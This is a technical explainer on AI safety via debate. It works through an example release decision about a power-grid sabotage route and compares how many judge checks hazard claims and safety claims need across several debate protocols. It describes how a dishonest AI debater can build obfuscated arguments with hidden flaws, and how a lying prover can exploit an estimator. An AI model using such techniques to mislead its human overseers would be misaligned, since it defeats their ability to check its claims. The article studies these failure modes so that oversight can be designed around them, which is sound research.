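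In the grid debate, the safety debater could write out all 64 steps of the model for each of the 161,700 sets, about 10.3 million lines in total. The hazard debater would point to a line that does not follow from the one before, or to a run that ends in a blackout. The pointer takes 24 bits, 18 to identify the set and 6 to identify the step.

No judge could decide with far fewer readings. If each bit she reads can determine where she looks next, ℓ readings allow her to reach at most 2^ℓ different places, so a verdict that depends on all n bits requires at least log₂ n readings. Choosing places at random saves her at most three readings, if she accepts an error rate of up to one third. The paper's headline figure of about 20 readings for a million-bit question is this minimum. The number its method requires depends on the size of the circuit, and with 10¹² gates the judge would need 43. Both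 figures are tiny, and each is practically the same for both claims, since changing which debater speaks first alters the count by at most one.

It is less clear what these figures mean for a human judge. Both debaters need to know the circuit that produces the verdict, and nobody has such a circuit for a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of a judge whose workings are hidden as an open question. In a real release debate, one "bit" might also be the answer to whether the control room could have reacted within four minutes, and the judge would need much longer to settle that than to read a one or a zero.

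### The cost to the debaters

Cross-examination and the count of the judge's readings both leave out the debaters' own work. The hazard debater has to find the one bad line among 10.3 million before pointing to it. This is manageable for the small grid, because a single computer taking one second per run could test all 161,700 sets in about 45 hours. A grid of 1,000 substations and a saboteur who can disable ten at once give about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. The debate grows only from 18 halvings to 78, but a computer testing a billion sets a second would need more than eight million years to try them all.

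Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes unlimited computing power as too strong an assumption. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* adds that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it, and that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, which are at least as difficult as anything in NP. Finding a misuse route, which is only the hazard debater's first move, could be one of those cases.

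The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on the judge knowing that the debaters play optimally. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains that such a judge can trust the outcome of a debate but may not be able to verify it. If she can rely only on what she can verify, debate can settle only problems in NP rather than all of those in PSPACE, and the safety claim is again the harder one to prove. A working set of substations would still count against release if the hazard debater showed it to her, but the hazard debater's silence would prove safety only if it always finds a misuse route when one exists.

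## Why real debaters can miss a route, and how false arguments hide their flaw

A hazard debater with limited computing power can check one set of substations in a second, but it cannot try every set of ten on the grid with 1,000 substations.

A sensible debater might start its search with the busiest substations, because losing those puts the most strain on the rest of the grid. But if the fatal set consists of ten small substations that nobody would think to group together, the search may never reach it. The debate will then end without a route, even though the answer is unsafe and one second of computing on that set would prove it.

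In slides for a 2024 machine learning conference, Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave this motivation for their work: "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one." This usually helps oversight, since a weak judge can check what a strong AI has found. In a release debate, though, the hazard debater has to find the hazard, and if it searches badly, a false safety claim survives. The safety debater may also be able to argue in a way that makes the search harder.

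### The human debates of 2020

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played the AI debaters. The debaters knew a fair amount of physics and argued about physics problems. The judges were online workers who knew little physics, so the gap between them and the debaters represented the gap between people and a very capable AI. The first judges did poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention, so the researchers began screening judges. A judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which ensured that the debated problems would be hard for her.

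One problem was about what happens to the water level when icebergs containing various things melt. Others were about a circular train track and a ball on a string.

Free discussion did not work. Barnes told Filan in a 2021 interview for AXRP, a podcast on AI alignment, that a dishonest debater could dodge a criticism by pretending it referred to something else. The researchers therefore gave the debate a structure. In each round the debaters state the claims that support their answers, one disputed claim goes forward to the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. A debater can choose which claim goes forward by giving up a small part of its score. If it knows where its opponent's mistake is, it regains those points when the judge sees the mistake, but if its opponent has made no mistake, it keeps giving up points without regaining them.

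This rule depends on the debaters knowing where the mistakes are. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this an obfuscated argument. It has many steps, and only a few are wrong. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

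A liar can use the same words against a correct argument, by insisting that there must be an error somewhere in it. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it probably contains no serious error, and another who says it probably does. Checking a single step is unlikely to tell her which debater is right, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

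Honest arguments are often long. Barnes and Christiano published parts of two as trees, in which each claim branches into the claims that support it. With less than half of each tree written out, each already had around 30 claims. At the ends of the branches, the widest disagreement between the debaters was between roughly 100 per cent confidence in a claim and 96 per cent. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim, which the researchers thought was probably asking too much. Few people can tell by reading a claim about buoyancy whether it is 97 or 99 per cent likely to be right, but the difference matters in a long argument. If an argument has 30 independent steps and each is 99 per cent likely to be right, it has a 74 per cent chance of being free of error. At 97 per cent per step, the chance is 40 per cent.

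### How to build an argument with a hidden flaw

In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater starts with the answer it has to defend and picks a related claim. The claim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It also has to be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats this process many times. Either it ends up defending something true, or it collects so many useful false claims that it can easily support a false answer.

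A safety debater defending a dangerous grid answer might claim that failures in the north never spread south. That could well be true even if the answer is dangerous, because the fatal set might lie entirely in the south. If the claim is false, the safety debater can use it to wrongly rule out half the grid, and the hazard debater doesn't know whether to attack it.

In formal logic the recipe can leave exactly one false step, however long the argument. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A whose truth neither debater knows, and asserts "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is the mistake if A is false, and the second is the mistake if A is true. The debater can then split each assertion again. To defend any statement S, it picks another unknown statement B and asserts "if B, then S", together with the claim that S follows from "if B, then S". If S is true, both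 assertions hold. If S is false, exactly one fails, depending on B. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument rests on 1,024 claims, one of which is false. If each unknown statement was as likely to be true as false, any of the claims is equally likely to be the false one. A judge who follows a single path down to a single claim will find nothing wrong 1,023 times out of 1,024.

Better scoring helps only a little. Barnes and Christiano noticed that picking the debater with the better answer rewards overconfidence. If a claim is 98 per cent likely to be true, a debater who says 99.99 per cent will look better 98 times out of 100. They switched to a rule that measures how much evidence the outcome gives for one debater's probabilities over the other's, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Over thousands of debates, this would catch the debater who is sure of all 1,024 claims. But in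 a debate about a single answer, the judge will almost certainly reach a true claim, and the overconfident debater will win.

The experiments support this less strongly than the logic does. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown that debaters can build false arguments that hide their flaw. The team wrote and reviewed several such arguments and concluded that a practised debater could probably produce them in general, but she did not think other people should necessarily believe this. No one had systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws. In mechanics, Barnes could sometimes sense that an argument was fishy, because reasoning about energy is usually simpler than reasoning about forces. In quantum physics, she said, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A debater with this kind of intuition would still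 have to justify it to a judge who lacks it.

### No factor here, none there

Someone can know that a thing exists without being able to find it. For example, if an odd number n is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime. A computer can calculate this remainder with about a dozen squarings, and the calculation doesn't reveal the factors of 8,051.

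Suppose a dishonest debater still claims that 8,051 is prime. It argues that 8,051 has no prime factor up to 44 and none from 45 to 89. It can stop at 89 because two factors of 90 or more would multiply to at least 8,100. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which from the remainder. For a number this small, the judge can try the 24 primes up to 89 and find that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

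Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. There are more than 10³⁰⁰ possible prime factors, so nobody can check them all. The dishonest debater picks a number X that the debaters think is about as likely to be above a factor as below it, then claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X and none greater than X. If the honest debater could reliably tell which claim to attack, it could keep narrowing the range and factor RSA-2048.

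The rules let the honest debater express exactly what it knows. It can give the claim about numbers below X a probability of 50 per cent, and the claim about numbers above X a probability of zero if there is nothing below X. But to defend that zero, it has to rely on its proof that RSA-2048 is not prime. The dishonest debater replies that the proof must contain a mistake, though it can't say where.

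Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would work. Checking the proof that a primality test is correct is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, and the honest debater might persuade the judge of that. The judge would then give much more weight to a failure to find a mistake in the proof than to a failure to find a factor. They suggest that judges could learn to recognise and reject arguments like the dishonest debater's.

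A safety claim in a release debate has the same form as "none below X and none above X", because both deny that something exists. The safety debater argues that there is no working set in the north, none in the south, and none that combines the two. If the judge adopts the remedy and rejects all arguments of this kind, she is protected from a false safety claim about a dangerous answer, but the safety debater loses its most natural way of defending a harmless one.

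### What debaters with limited computing power can prove

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that someone could verify with that much computing power. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

MA, short for Merlin-Arthur, is a version of NP in which the checker may use randomness. Merlin, who is all-powerful but untrustworthy, sends Arthur a single message. Arthur has polynomial time to check it and may toss coins. A problem is in MA if, whenever the answer is yes, some message makes Arthur accept with probability above two thirds, and whenever the answer is no, every message makes him accept with probability below one third. Arthur can make mistakes as rare as he likes by repeating the check and taking the majority result.

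Limited debaters end up in this class because they can no longer count on finding a flaw without going through the whole argument. Only arguments short enough to go through in full are safe. But Barnes and Christiano point out that a debater could write out an argument that short, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every line. The hope had been that debaters would use their own shortcuts to guide a judge through arguments far too long to write down.

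This also removes the equality between the hazard claim and the safety claim. PSPACE contains the opposite of every problem in it, and nobody has shown the same for MA. Merlin can show that some set of ten substations blacks out the model grid by sending Arthur the set, but nobody knows of a short message that would always work for showing that no such set exists. Even for the hazard claim, a limited debater still has to find the set.

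The restriction to MA also excludes much ordinary expertise. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of something without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An engineer who has studied hundreds of grids may rightly judge an answer harmless or dangerous from what she has seen elsewhere, even if she has never put her reasons into an argument.

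### A missed route and an impossible step

Either debater can use obfuscation to defend a false claim. The safety debater has to hide one working route among a huge number that fail, while the hazard debater has to hide one impossible step in a route that otherwise looks plausible. The hazard debater seems to have the harder job, because it has to commit to a particular route, and its opponent then has only that route to examine.

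When a computer can check a step, the safety debater can catch a false claim about it. If the hazard debater lies about how the failure spreads from its chosen substations, the safety debater can rerun the model and compare the 64 time steps. If the hazard debater misquotes a log of past disturbances, the safety debater can look up the log. The size of the grid hardly matters, since the safety debater has to check only the substations that the hazard debater named.

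Once the safety debater has found the flaw, it also has less to prove, because one failed step defeats the route. When the safety claim is false, the hazard debater has to find a route and then defend all six of its steps, and the safety debater can dispute any of them, honestly or not.

The advantage shrinks when the impossible step is itself a claim that something doesn't exist. Suppose the hazard debater says that the operators cannot stop the failure, and the operators can disconnect any four of 200 lines. That gives them about 64.7 million combinations, 400 times the number of sets a saboteur could choose from on the small grid. If only one combination would contain the failure, the safety debater has to find it among all of these. The safety debater may know from experience that such failures can nearly always be contained and still not know how to contain this one. It can start with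 the lines closest to the overload, but it faces the same kind of search that the hazard debater faces when a safety claim is false.

The physics debates give another reason for doubt. The question about melting icebergs concerned a single, fully described situation, so it resembled one misuse route more than a claim about all of them. The debaters did not have to search a vast number of possible situations for one that behaved differently. Yet Barnes and Christiano wrote false arguments about this question whose early branches never showed which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by looking over every claim. A hazard debater could similarly hide a mistake about how the failure spreads. It could argue from hundreds of claims about relays, voltages and the habits of control-room staff, so the judge would have to insist that it run the model instead.

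A false hazard claim is easier to expose than a false safety claim when the false step is a calculation or a matter of record and the judge can make the hazard debater present it as one. The difference may be small when the false step is a claim that something is absent, or a judgement that the debater can break into steps however it likes.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes obfuscation much harder by not letting the debater choose how to divide its argument. The rules set out in advance a procedure for settling the question, written as instructions that a person could follow given enough time. As with the circuit of logic gates, one debater writes out every step, and the other, who has also carried out the procedure, points to a wrong step for the judge to check.

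The name refers to the effort required of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, little more than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the judge needs far less. If human judgements are consistent, the number the judge has to consult doesn't grow with the length of the record. The honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, because extra power can't make a wrong line right.

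The false argument about RSA-2048 would fail under these rules. A judge cannot check "There is no factor below X" as a single step, so the liar would have to write out the divisions behind it, and there are far too many to write. An obfuscated argument depends on making large claims without showing the steps behind them, but here the debater has to show all of those steps before its opponent replies.

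Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for uncertain steps, which the 2018 protocol could not handle because a dishonest debater could choose how they turned out. For each one, the debater writing the record states a probability. Copies of the two debaters then each supply a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. The debaters add the numbers and keep only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is no higher than the stated probability, the event happens. The result is random as long as one debater picks its number at random, so the hazard debater can no longer choose outcomes in which twenty substations fail in a row. If the opponent thinks a stated probability is wrong, it stops the debate and the judge estimates the true value by sampling human opinion.

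Even for a procedure whose final result shifts by no more than the individual judgements in it do, the constants in the published proof call for about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. A more careful proof could presumably reduce that number, but a "constant" number of human judgements is not necessarily small.

A hazard claim fits doubly-efficient debate quite well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the most important cases for safety are those in which an AI proposes a plan and argues at length that it would have the desired outcome. A misuse route is such a plan. The hazard debater presents the route and justifies it in writing, and the safety debater looks for a bad step. Even the claim that no combination of four lines contains the failure is manageable in the model. Running 64.7 million one-second simulations would take 1,000 computers about 18 hours, and the record would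 have about four billion lines.

If the answer is dangerous and the hazard debater has already found a working route, the theorem guarantees that it can win with a reasonable amount of effort. That effort does not include the work of finding the route, and the theorem does not show how to find one.

To use the same method for a safety claim, the safety debater would need a written procedure that rules out every route. On the small grid, it can do this by writing out every run of the model. On the grid with 1,000 substations, that record would be far too long. Nobody could even list the runs needed to cover every possible misuse of two hundred pages of control theory. The debater would instead need a shorter argument that covers all the routes at once, and the protocol does not supply one.

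Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their theorems apply to conclusions that a person could have verified by reading the whole record. They leave open whether another protocol could give the honest debater an efficient strategy when no such record exists. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by the same three researchers, offers such a protocol for claims that a few small errors cannot overturn. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, which they admit may overestimate AI systems.

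### Debaters of equal strength

Most debate protocols also need the two debaters to be about equally capable. Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is much stronger, it may be able to tell lies the other cannot refute. They propose using the same model for both sides. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations from earlier in the debate, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it works. They say this would make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

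Two copies of the same model can still have unequal tasks. When an answer is dangerous, the hazard debater has to find a route, while the safety debater only has to build an argument whose flaw is hard to find, and the recipe for doing that takes little effort. A hazard debater as capable as its opponent may therefore not be capable enough.

Identical models can also differ in what they know. Someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the result, but an equally clever person who sees only the result does not. If the safety debater had found a working route and was hiding it, sharing its activations with the hazard debater might reveal the route. But in an obfuscated argument neither debater knows where the flaw is, so the activations may not contain that information.

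Doubly-efficient debate requires the honest debater to be able to carry out an agreed procedure, but not to match its opponent's strength. This condition is more useful for a release decision because the operators could test in advance whether the hazard debater can run the grid model correctly. They could not easily test whether it matches a safety debater whose full abilities they don't know. However, the condition can be used only where an agreed procedure exists, and most safety claims don't have one.

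*How to Avoid Debate* proposes removing the second debater, which would avoid the problem of matching the two. But if one wrong human judgement can change the result of a calculation, the judge has to check every judgement herself. A claim that no misuse route works has this weakness, because a single working route disproves it. If the operators removed the hazard debater, the judge would have to search for misuse routes herself.

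## How many checks a hazard claim and a safety claim each need

A judge who has to look for misuse routes herself needs to know when she can stop. Suppose the safety debater says that no set of three substations can black out the small grid, and she examines 1,000 of the 161,700 sets without finding a dangerous one. If exactly one dangerous set exists, she had only a 0.6 per cent chance of finding it. Debate theorists have designed protocols that choose the checks for her, and have proved the minimum number of checks any such protocol needs. That minimum is small for checking a named route, but close to the total number of routes for checking the claim that no route works.

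### Prover-estimator debate

In an obfuscated argument, the honest debater knows that there is a flaw but can't find it. Prover-estimator debate asks that debater for something easier, which is the probability that each part of the argument is true. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* first set out the protocol in 2025. A corrected version followed in July 2026, after Chen, Li and Xun, who are now among its authors, found an error in the main theorem. The corrected protocol has six steps:

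1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, for example with "this answer is safe to release". Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the safety claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims, using a rule that fixes how the subclaims settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
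4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns these marks into a verdict on the main claim. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim. The debate continues on that subclaim, starting from the probability that Bob gave it.
6. When the subclaims are simple enough, the judge decides the last one herself, and Alice gains or loses by comparing Bob's figure with the judge's verdict.

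Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

The fourth step catches Bob if he contradicts himself. Suppose he gives a true claim a 30 per cent probability, and Alice says this is too low. She supports the claim with nine studies and a rule that most of them must hold up. If Bob's probabilities for the studies imply an 80 per cent chance that most of them do, Alice gains half the round's stake on average. Bob can avoid this by underrating the studies too, but then Alice continues with the study he underrated most, and the next round has a higher stake.

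The stakes grow each round by a fixed factor ρ, which the designers choose in advance. Bob can lie for several rounds, but he eventually has to return to the truth or face the judge's verdict. An honest Alice then gains enough to outweigh her earlier losses. If her arguments are suitable and she splits the claim d times, her expected total is at least 1/ρ^(d+1).

Bob's uncertainty protects him when Alice is lying and neither of them knows where the flaw is. Suppose Alice claims that all 161,700 sets are harmless when one is dangerous. Bob says that exactly one set is dangerous and that each is equally likely to be it. Alice can do no better than pick a set at random, and that set is almost certainly harmless. Bob gave it a 1 in 161,700 chance of being dangerous, so his error and her reward are both tiny.

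The theorem shows that Bob can do something similar against any fixed strategy of Alice's, using not much more computing power than she has. The proof builds his probabilities by gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections, each of which removes an error that Alice could have exploited. Nobody could run this procedure in practice, because it needs the true answers at every step. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but developers would have to find him by training. The bound on Bob's size also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so a real debate would have to split a long list a little at a time.

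### Why a true argument can lose

Now suppose that all 161,700 sets are harmless and Alice says so. Bob can reply as before that the answer is hazardous, that exactly one set is dangerous, and that it could be any of them. These statements are consistent. Alice picks a set, the judge finds it harmless, and Bob is again wrong by only 1 in 161,700. If ρ is 6 and Alice splits the claim once, she would earn 1/36 against an honest Bob, but she earns only 1/161,700 against this one. That is almost as little as she would earn by lying, so the operators can't tell from the score whether she is honest.

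To rule this out, the completeness half of the theorem requires a stable decomposition. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of differing from the truth. The decomposition is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most ρε of differing from the truth, however the errors are correlated. For example, suppose a conclusion is true only if ten subclaims are all true, and each subclaim is wrong 5 per cent of the time, but never at the same time as another. The conclusion would be wrong 50 per cent of the time, so ρ has to be at least 10.

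The 2025 preprint defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given the others, and the correction replaced this with the probability of each subclaim taken alone. The two measures can differ greatly for Bob's reply. If he says that exactly one of ten true subclaims is false, he gives each one only a 10 per cent chance of being false. But if the first nine are true, his reply implies that the tenth is certainly false, which is a gross error under the old measure. Bob still loses very little when Alice challenges a single subclaim.

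*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account that predates the correction, says that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety. Barnes points out in a comment that requiring stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. She adds that the open problem was how to let the true arguments win, since nobody doubted that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

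If Alice is the safety debater in a release debate, rejecting her true argument means the operators withhold a harmless answer, but if she is the hazard debater, they may release a dangerous one. Operators who care most about avoiding a catastrophe would therefore want the safety debater to be the prover. However, the safety debater's most obvious argument, that each route fails, taken one at a time, is about as unstable as an argument can be. Unless the debater finds a better one, the operators will withhold nearly every answer.

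### Proofs of "yes" and proofs of "no"

The theorem also assumes that every correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone could check in a limited time by consulting the judge. The proof has to exist, but nobody has to write it all out, because the debate covers only a small part of it. The question of whether a number is prime meets this condition, because two smaller factors prove that a number isn't prime, and mathematicians know how to write a short proof that a number is prime.

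Release questions often meet only half of the condition. A named route can prove that an answer is hazardous if the judge can settle each of its six steps. A record of every run of the model would prove safety on the small grid, but a manageable proof of safety may not exist for the grid with 1,000 substations or for two hundred pages of control theory.

The theorem does not cover a safety claim without a manageable proof, so it does not guarantee that such a claim can win if it is true or will lose if it is false.

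Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim that her argument raises. In the comments on the 2025 account, Irving explains why an argument must meet this requirement and be stable at the same time. If stability were enough, a prover could rewrite its claim in algebraic form, which would make the argument stable by spreading one error over a great many parts. But the new subclaims could be far too hard for the prover to answer.

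### Right on average

The guarantee in prover-estimator debate covers a collection of questions as a whole. If, on all but a very small share of the questions, Alice's arguments are stable and she can answer their subclaims, then at equilibrium she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a tolerance the designers choose. With ε at 1 per cent, ρ at 4 and three rounds of splitting, she answers more than 95 per cent correctly, provided each of the two conditions fails on at most one question in 25,600.

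If one oracle answer in a thousand is hazardous, Alice can call every answer safe and be right 99.9 per cent of the time. She would easily meet the guarantee while missing every hazard.

The equilibrium is also hard to train for because it has a leader and a follower. Alice commits to a strategy, and Bob then finds the best reply to it. If Alice changes her strategy, Bob may need a new reply.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe their work as the first attempt to train models with this protocol from start to finish. They used Llama models with one to eight billion parameters and questions about long reading passages, with a stronger model standing in for the judge. They updated the estimator (Bob) in every iteration and the prover (Alice) in every fifth, so that Bob could keep up. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover barely changed from its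 starting model. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou do not regard this as a refutation of the theory, and they did not get far enough to test it against hidden flaws. Their models were also very small, and they followed the 2025 version of the protocol. Their result does show that ordinary training can fail to reach an equilibrium that exists in theory.

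### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Li and colleagues replaced this protocol in October 2026 with a simpler one that gives a guarantee for each question. Alice splits her claim as before, but now she says which subclaims are true and which are false. She loses at once if her answers don't support her main claim under the agreed rule. Bob then measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. If the sensitivity is above the limit ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same measurement, and Alice has to defend her answer to it. After d splits, the judge decides whether the subclaim they have reached is true.

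Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, not estimate whether any of it is true. This should be much easier than finding the flaw.

Sensitivity, or fractional block sensitivity in full, has an exact definition. Take the answers that Alice has given for the subclaims. A group of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all of its answers at once would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Subject to that, he makes the total weight as small as he can:

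minimise Σ tᵢ, subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

The sensitivity is the smallest possible total. Finding it is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. Observation A.7 in the corrected prover-estimator paper shows that a decomposition is ρ-stable exactly when its sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ, so the two protocols require the same kind of argument.

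Suppose Alice concludes that most of 600 published papers support her claim because, she says, 400 of them do. Her conclusion is false only if at least 100 of those 400 don't support the claim, since that leaves at most 300, which is not more than half of 600. Bob gives each of the 400 a weight of 1/100, so every group of 100 has a total weight of 1. The sensitivity is 400/100, or 4. If Alice's conclusion is false, a random pick from the 400 has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a paper that doesn't support her claim.

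Li and colleagues contrast this with a closer vote, in which Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her. One bad paper would overturn the result, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. If Alice says that all n parts of an argument are true and her conclusion needs every one, the sensitivity is n.

The general proof works the same way. If Alice's main claim is false, the subclaims she has answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse her conclusion. That block has weight at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ. Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so he picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. The same bound holds at each level, so after d levels he catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

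This chance of catching a lie can be small, but it applies to every false claim and every strategy Alice might use. The debaters can repeat the debate until the chance of missing a lie is as low as the operators want. Each debater also does best by following the protocol honestly, whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't need a new strategy when Alice changes hers.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, a judge can also check a single prover, without a second debater, by spot-checking roughly 1/ε questions if the result would survive wrong answers to a share ε of them. Li and colleagues show that this is a special case of low sensitivity. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tested a related single-prover method on majority votes over partial views of images. The researchers selected 50 images for which the result would survive changes to at least an eighth of the answers. They acknowledge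 that, for such a majority vote, the verifier could have sampled about as many views without any prover, and that the test doesn't show whether more complex questions are as robust.

### The count for the grid

Li and colleagues do not discuss power grids or release decisions. The figures below apply their formulas to the small grid and do not appear in any of the papers. These figures are based on the assumptions that the hazard debater has already found its route and that the judge can settle each final claim with one check.

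The hazard claim is "one of these routes works". The hazard debater marks one route as working and the others as failing. Only the failure of the marked route can overturn the claim, so the sensitivity at this level is 1. The marked route works only if all six of its steps hold, so the sensitivity at the next level is 6. The product of the two sensitivities is 6.

For the safety claim, "none of these routes works", the debater marks all 161,700 routes as failing. The claim is false if even one route works, so the sensitivity is 161,700. The next level does not increase the sensitivity, because the debater can name one failed step for each route, and that step alone is enough to make the route fail.

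Each random check catches a false claim with probability at least 1 divided by the product. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, the judge needs enough checks that the chance of missing it every time is no more than 5 per cent.

| | Hazard claim | Safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at the top level | 1 | 161,700 |
| Sensitivity over the steps of a route | 6 | 1 |
| Product | 6 | 161,700 |
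| Random checks for 95 per cent confidence | 17 | about 484,000 |
| Fewest checks possible at 5 per cent error | 6 | about 145,500 |

The judge would need 484,000 random checks for 161,700 sets because she would pick some sets more than once. If she crossed off each set as she went, she would need 153,615 checks to reach 95 per cent. For the hazard claim, she could check all six steps and be certain. Random checking saves a lot of work when a claim rests on a majority of many papers, but hardly any when every part of the claim must be true.

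If each check takes ten minutes, one person needs an hour to do six checks and about twelve working years to do 145,500. On the large grid, the hazard claim would still need six checks, while the safety claim would need more than 10²³.

Splitting the safety claim more gradually doesn't reduce the total. If the debaters repeatedly halve the list of sets, each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but reaching a single set takes 18 splits, and their sensitivities multiply to 2^18, or 262,144.

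More opinions on each set don't help either. Citing nine experts on every set and relying on the majority protects the safety debater's claim against scattered mistakes by individual experts. But if one set is dangerous, the false reports still concern that set alone, and the judge has to find it among all the others. The sensitivity rises to about 291,000.

### Why no protocol can do much better

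The last row of the table comes from a lower bound, which shows that a cleverer protocol of this kind could not reduce the number of human judgements much. Li and colleagues prove the bound in a setting that favours the judge. Bob is honest and works with her, both can see Alice's whole argument, and they can question Alice as much as they like. The only limit is on how many human judgements they consult. If each split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and they are to be wrong at most a fraction ε of the time, they need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgements.

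Suppose the judge checks a safety claim by consulting 1,000 judgements, each about one of 161,700 sets. However she chooses them, at least one set has no more than a 1,000 in 161,700 chance of being examined. If that set is the dangerous one, she will probably see exactly what she would have seen if the answer were safe.

The bound is 90 per cent of the sets, rather than 95, because the judge may err in both directions. A judge could match it on average by accepting 5 per cent of claims without checking any sets, rejecting another 5 per cent the same way, and checking every set for the rest.

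The lower bound counts the judgements that Bob consults as well as those of the judge. If Bob can go through every set himself, as a computer running the model could on the small grid, the judge may need only one check. The bound is therefore compatible with the result of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which a judge of the same grid debate had to read only a 24-bit pointer and a few lines of the record, because an all-powerful hazard debater already knew which line was wrong.

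### What could change the count

The figure of 6 for the hazard claim is low partly because "the operators cannot stop it" counts as a single check. An experienced engineer might be able to judge that directly. If not, the hazard debater has to show that each of the 64.7 million ways of disconnecting four lines fails, and the sensitivity of the claim rises from 6 to about 64.7 million. The hazard claim would then need many more checks than the safety claim on the same small grid. It has the shorter proof only if the judge can decide whether something it says doesn't exist, such as a way to stop the failure, is really absent without checking every possibility.

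The bound also treats human judgement as a black box, so the judge and Bob can ask what a person would decide but can't examine how she decides it. Earlier theorems about a single all-powerful prover show that much stronger protocols exist when the checker can examine how the black box works. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for people, because it would be like reading the code behind someone's opinion. A grid model does have code that anyone can read, so its part of the question may need fewer checks. Neither protocol protects against a judge who is consistently wrong about one kind of question, since both treat her verdicts as the truth.

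A clue about where to look reduces the number of checks the most. If the hazard debater can tell from the layout of the grid that any dangerous set must include substation 34, only 4,851 sets remain to be checked. If it knows two of the three substations, 98 remain.

| What the hazard debater knows | Sets left | Random checks for 95 per cent confidence | Fewest checks at 5 per cent error |
|---|---|---|---|
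| Nothing | 161,700 | about 484,000 | about 145,500 |
| One substation | 4,851 | about 14,500 | about 4,400 |
| Two substations | 98 | 293 | 89 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures assume the clue is correct. If clues of this kind are right only four times out of five, the judge could check all 4,851 sets and still miss one dangerous answer in five.

Barnes thinks clues like these may separate good arguments from obfuscated ones. In the comments on the account by Brown-Cohen and Irving, she suggests looking for a protocol that can detect when the debaters would easily know which branch contained a flaw, if any did. A judge could then trust some long arguments that fail if any step is wrong. Nobody has yet designed such a protocol.

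In prover-estimator debate, Alice can profit from lying when she has a clue that Bob lacks. Suppose she says that an answer is safe while knowing that substations 34, 61 and 88 form a dangerous set. Bob knows only that some set is dangerous, so he rates this one as almost certainly harmless. Alice can then pick this set, say that Bob rated its safety too highly, and collect nearly all of the final stake. This earns her far more than an honest prover is guaranteed, even though it exposes her lie. Irving says in the same discussion that any such result needs Bob to know what Alice knows. The protocol of Li and colleagues avoids this particular trick because Bob picks the subclaim and Alice has to defend her original answer.

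The bound also assumes that the final checks are all different questions. If 161,700 subclaims depend on the same question, the judge has to ask it only once. For example, if the oracle's model doesn't fit the real grid, a single comparison with the grid's records could rule out every route that relies on that model.
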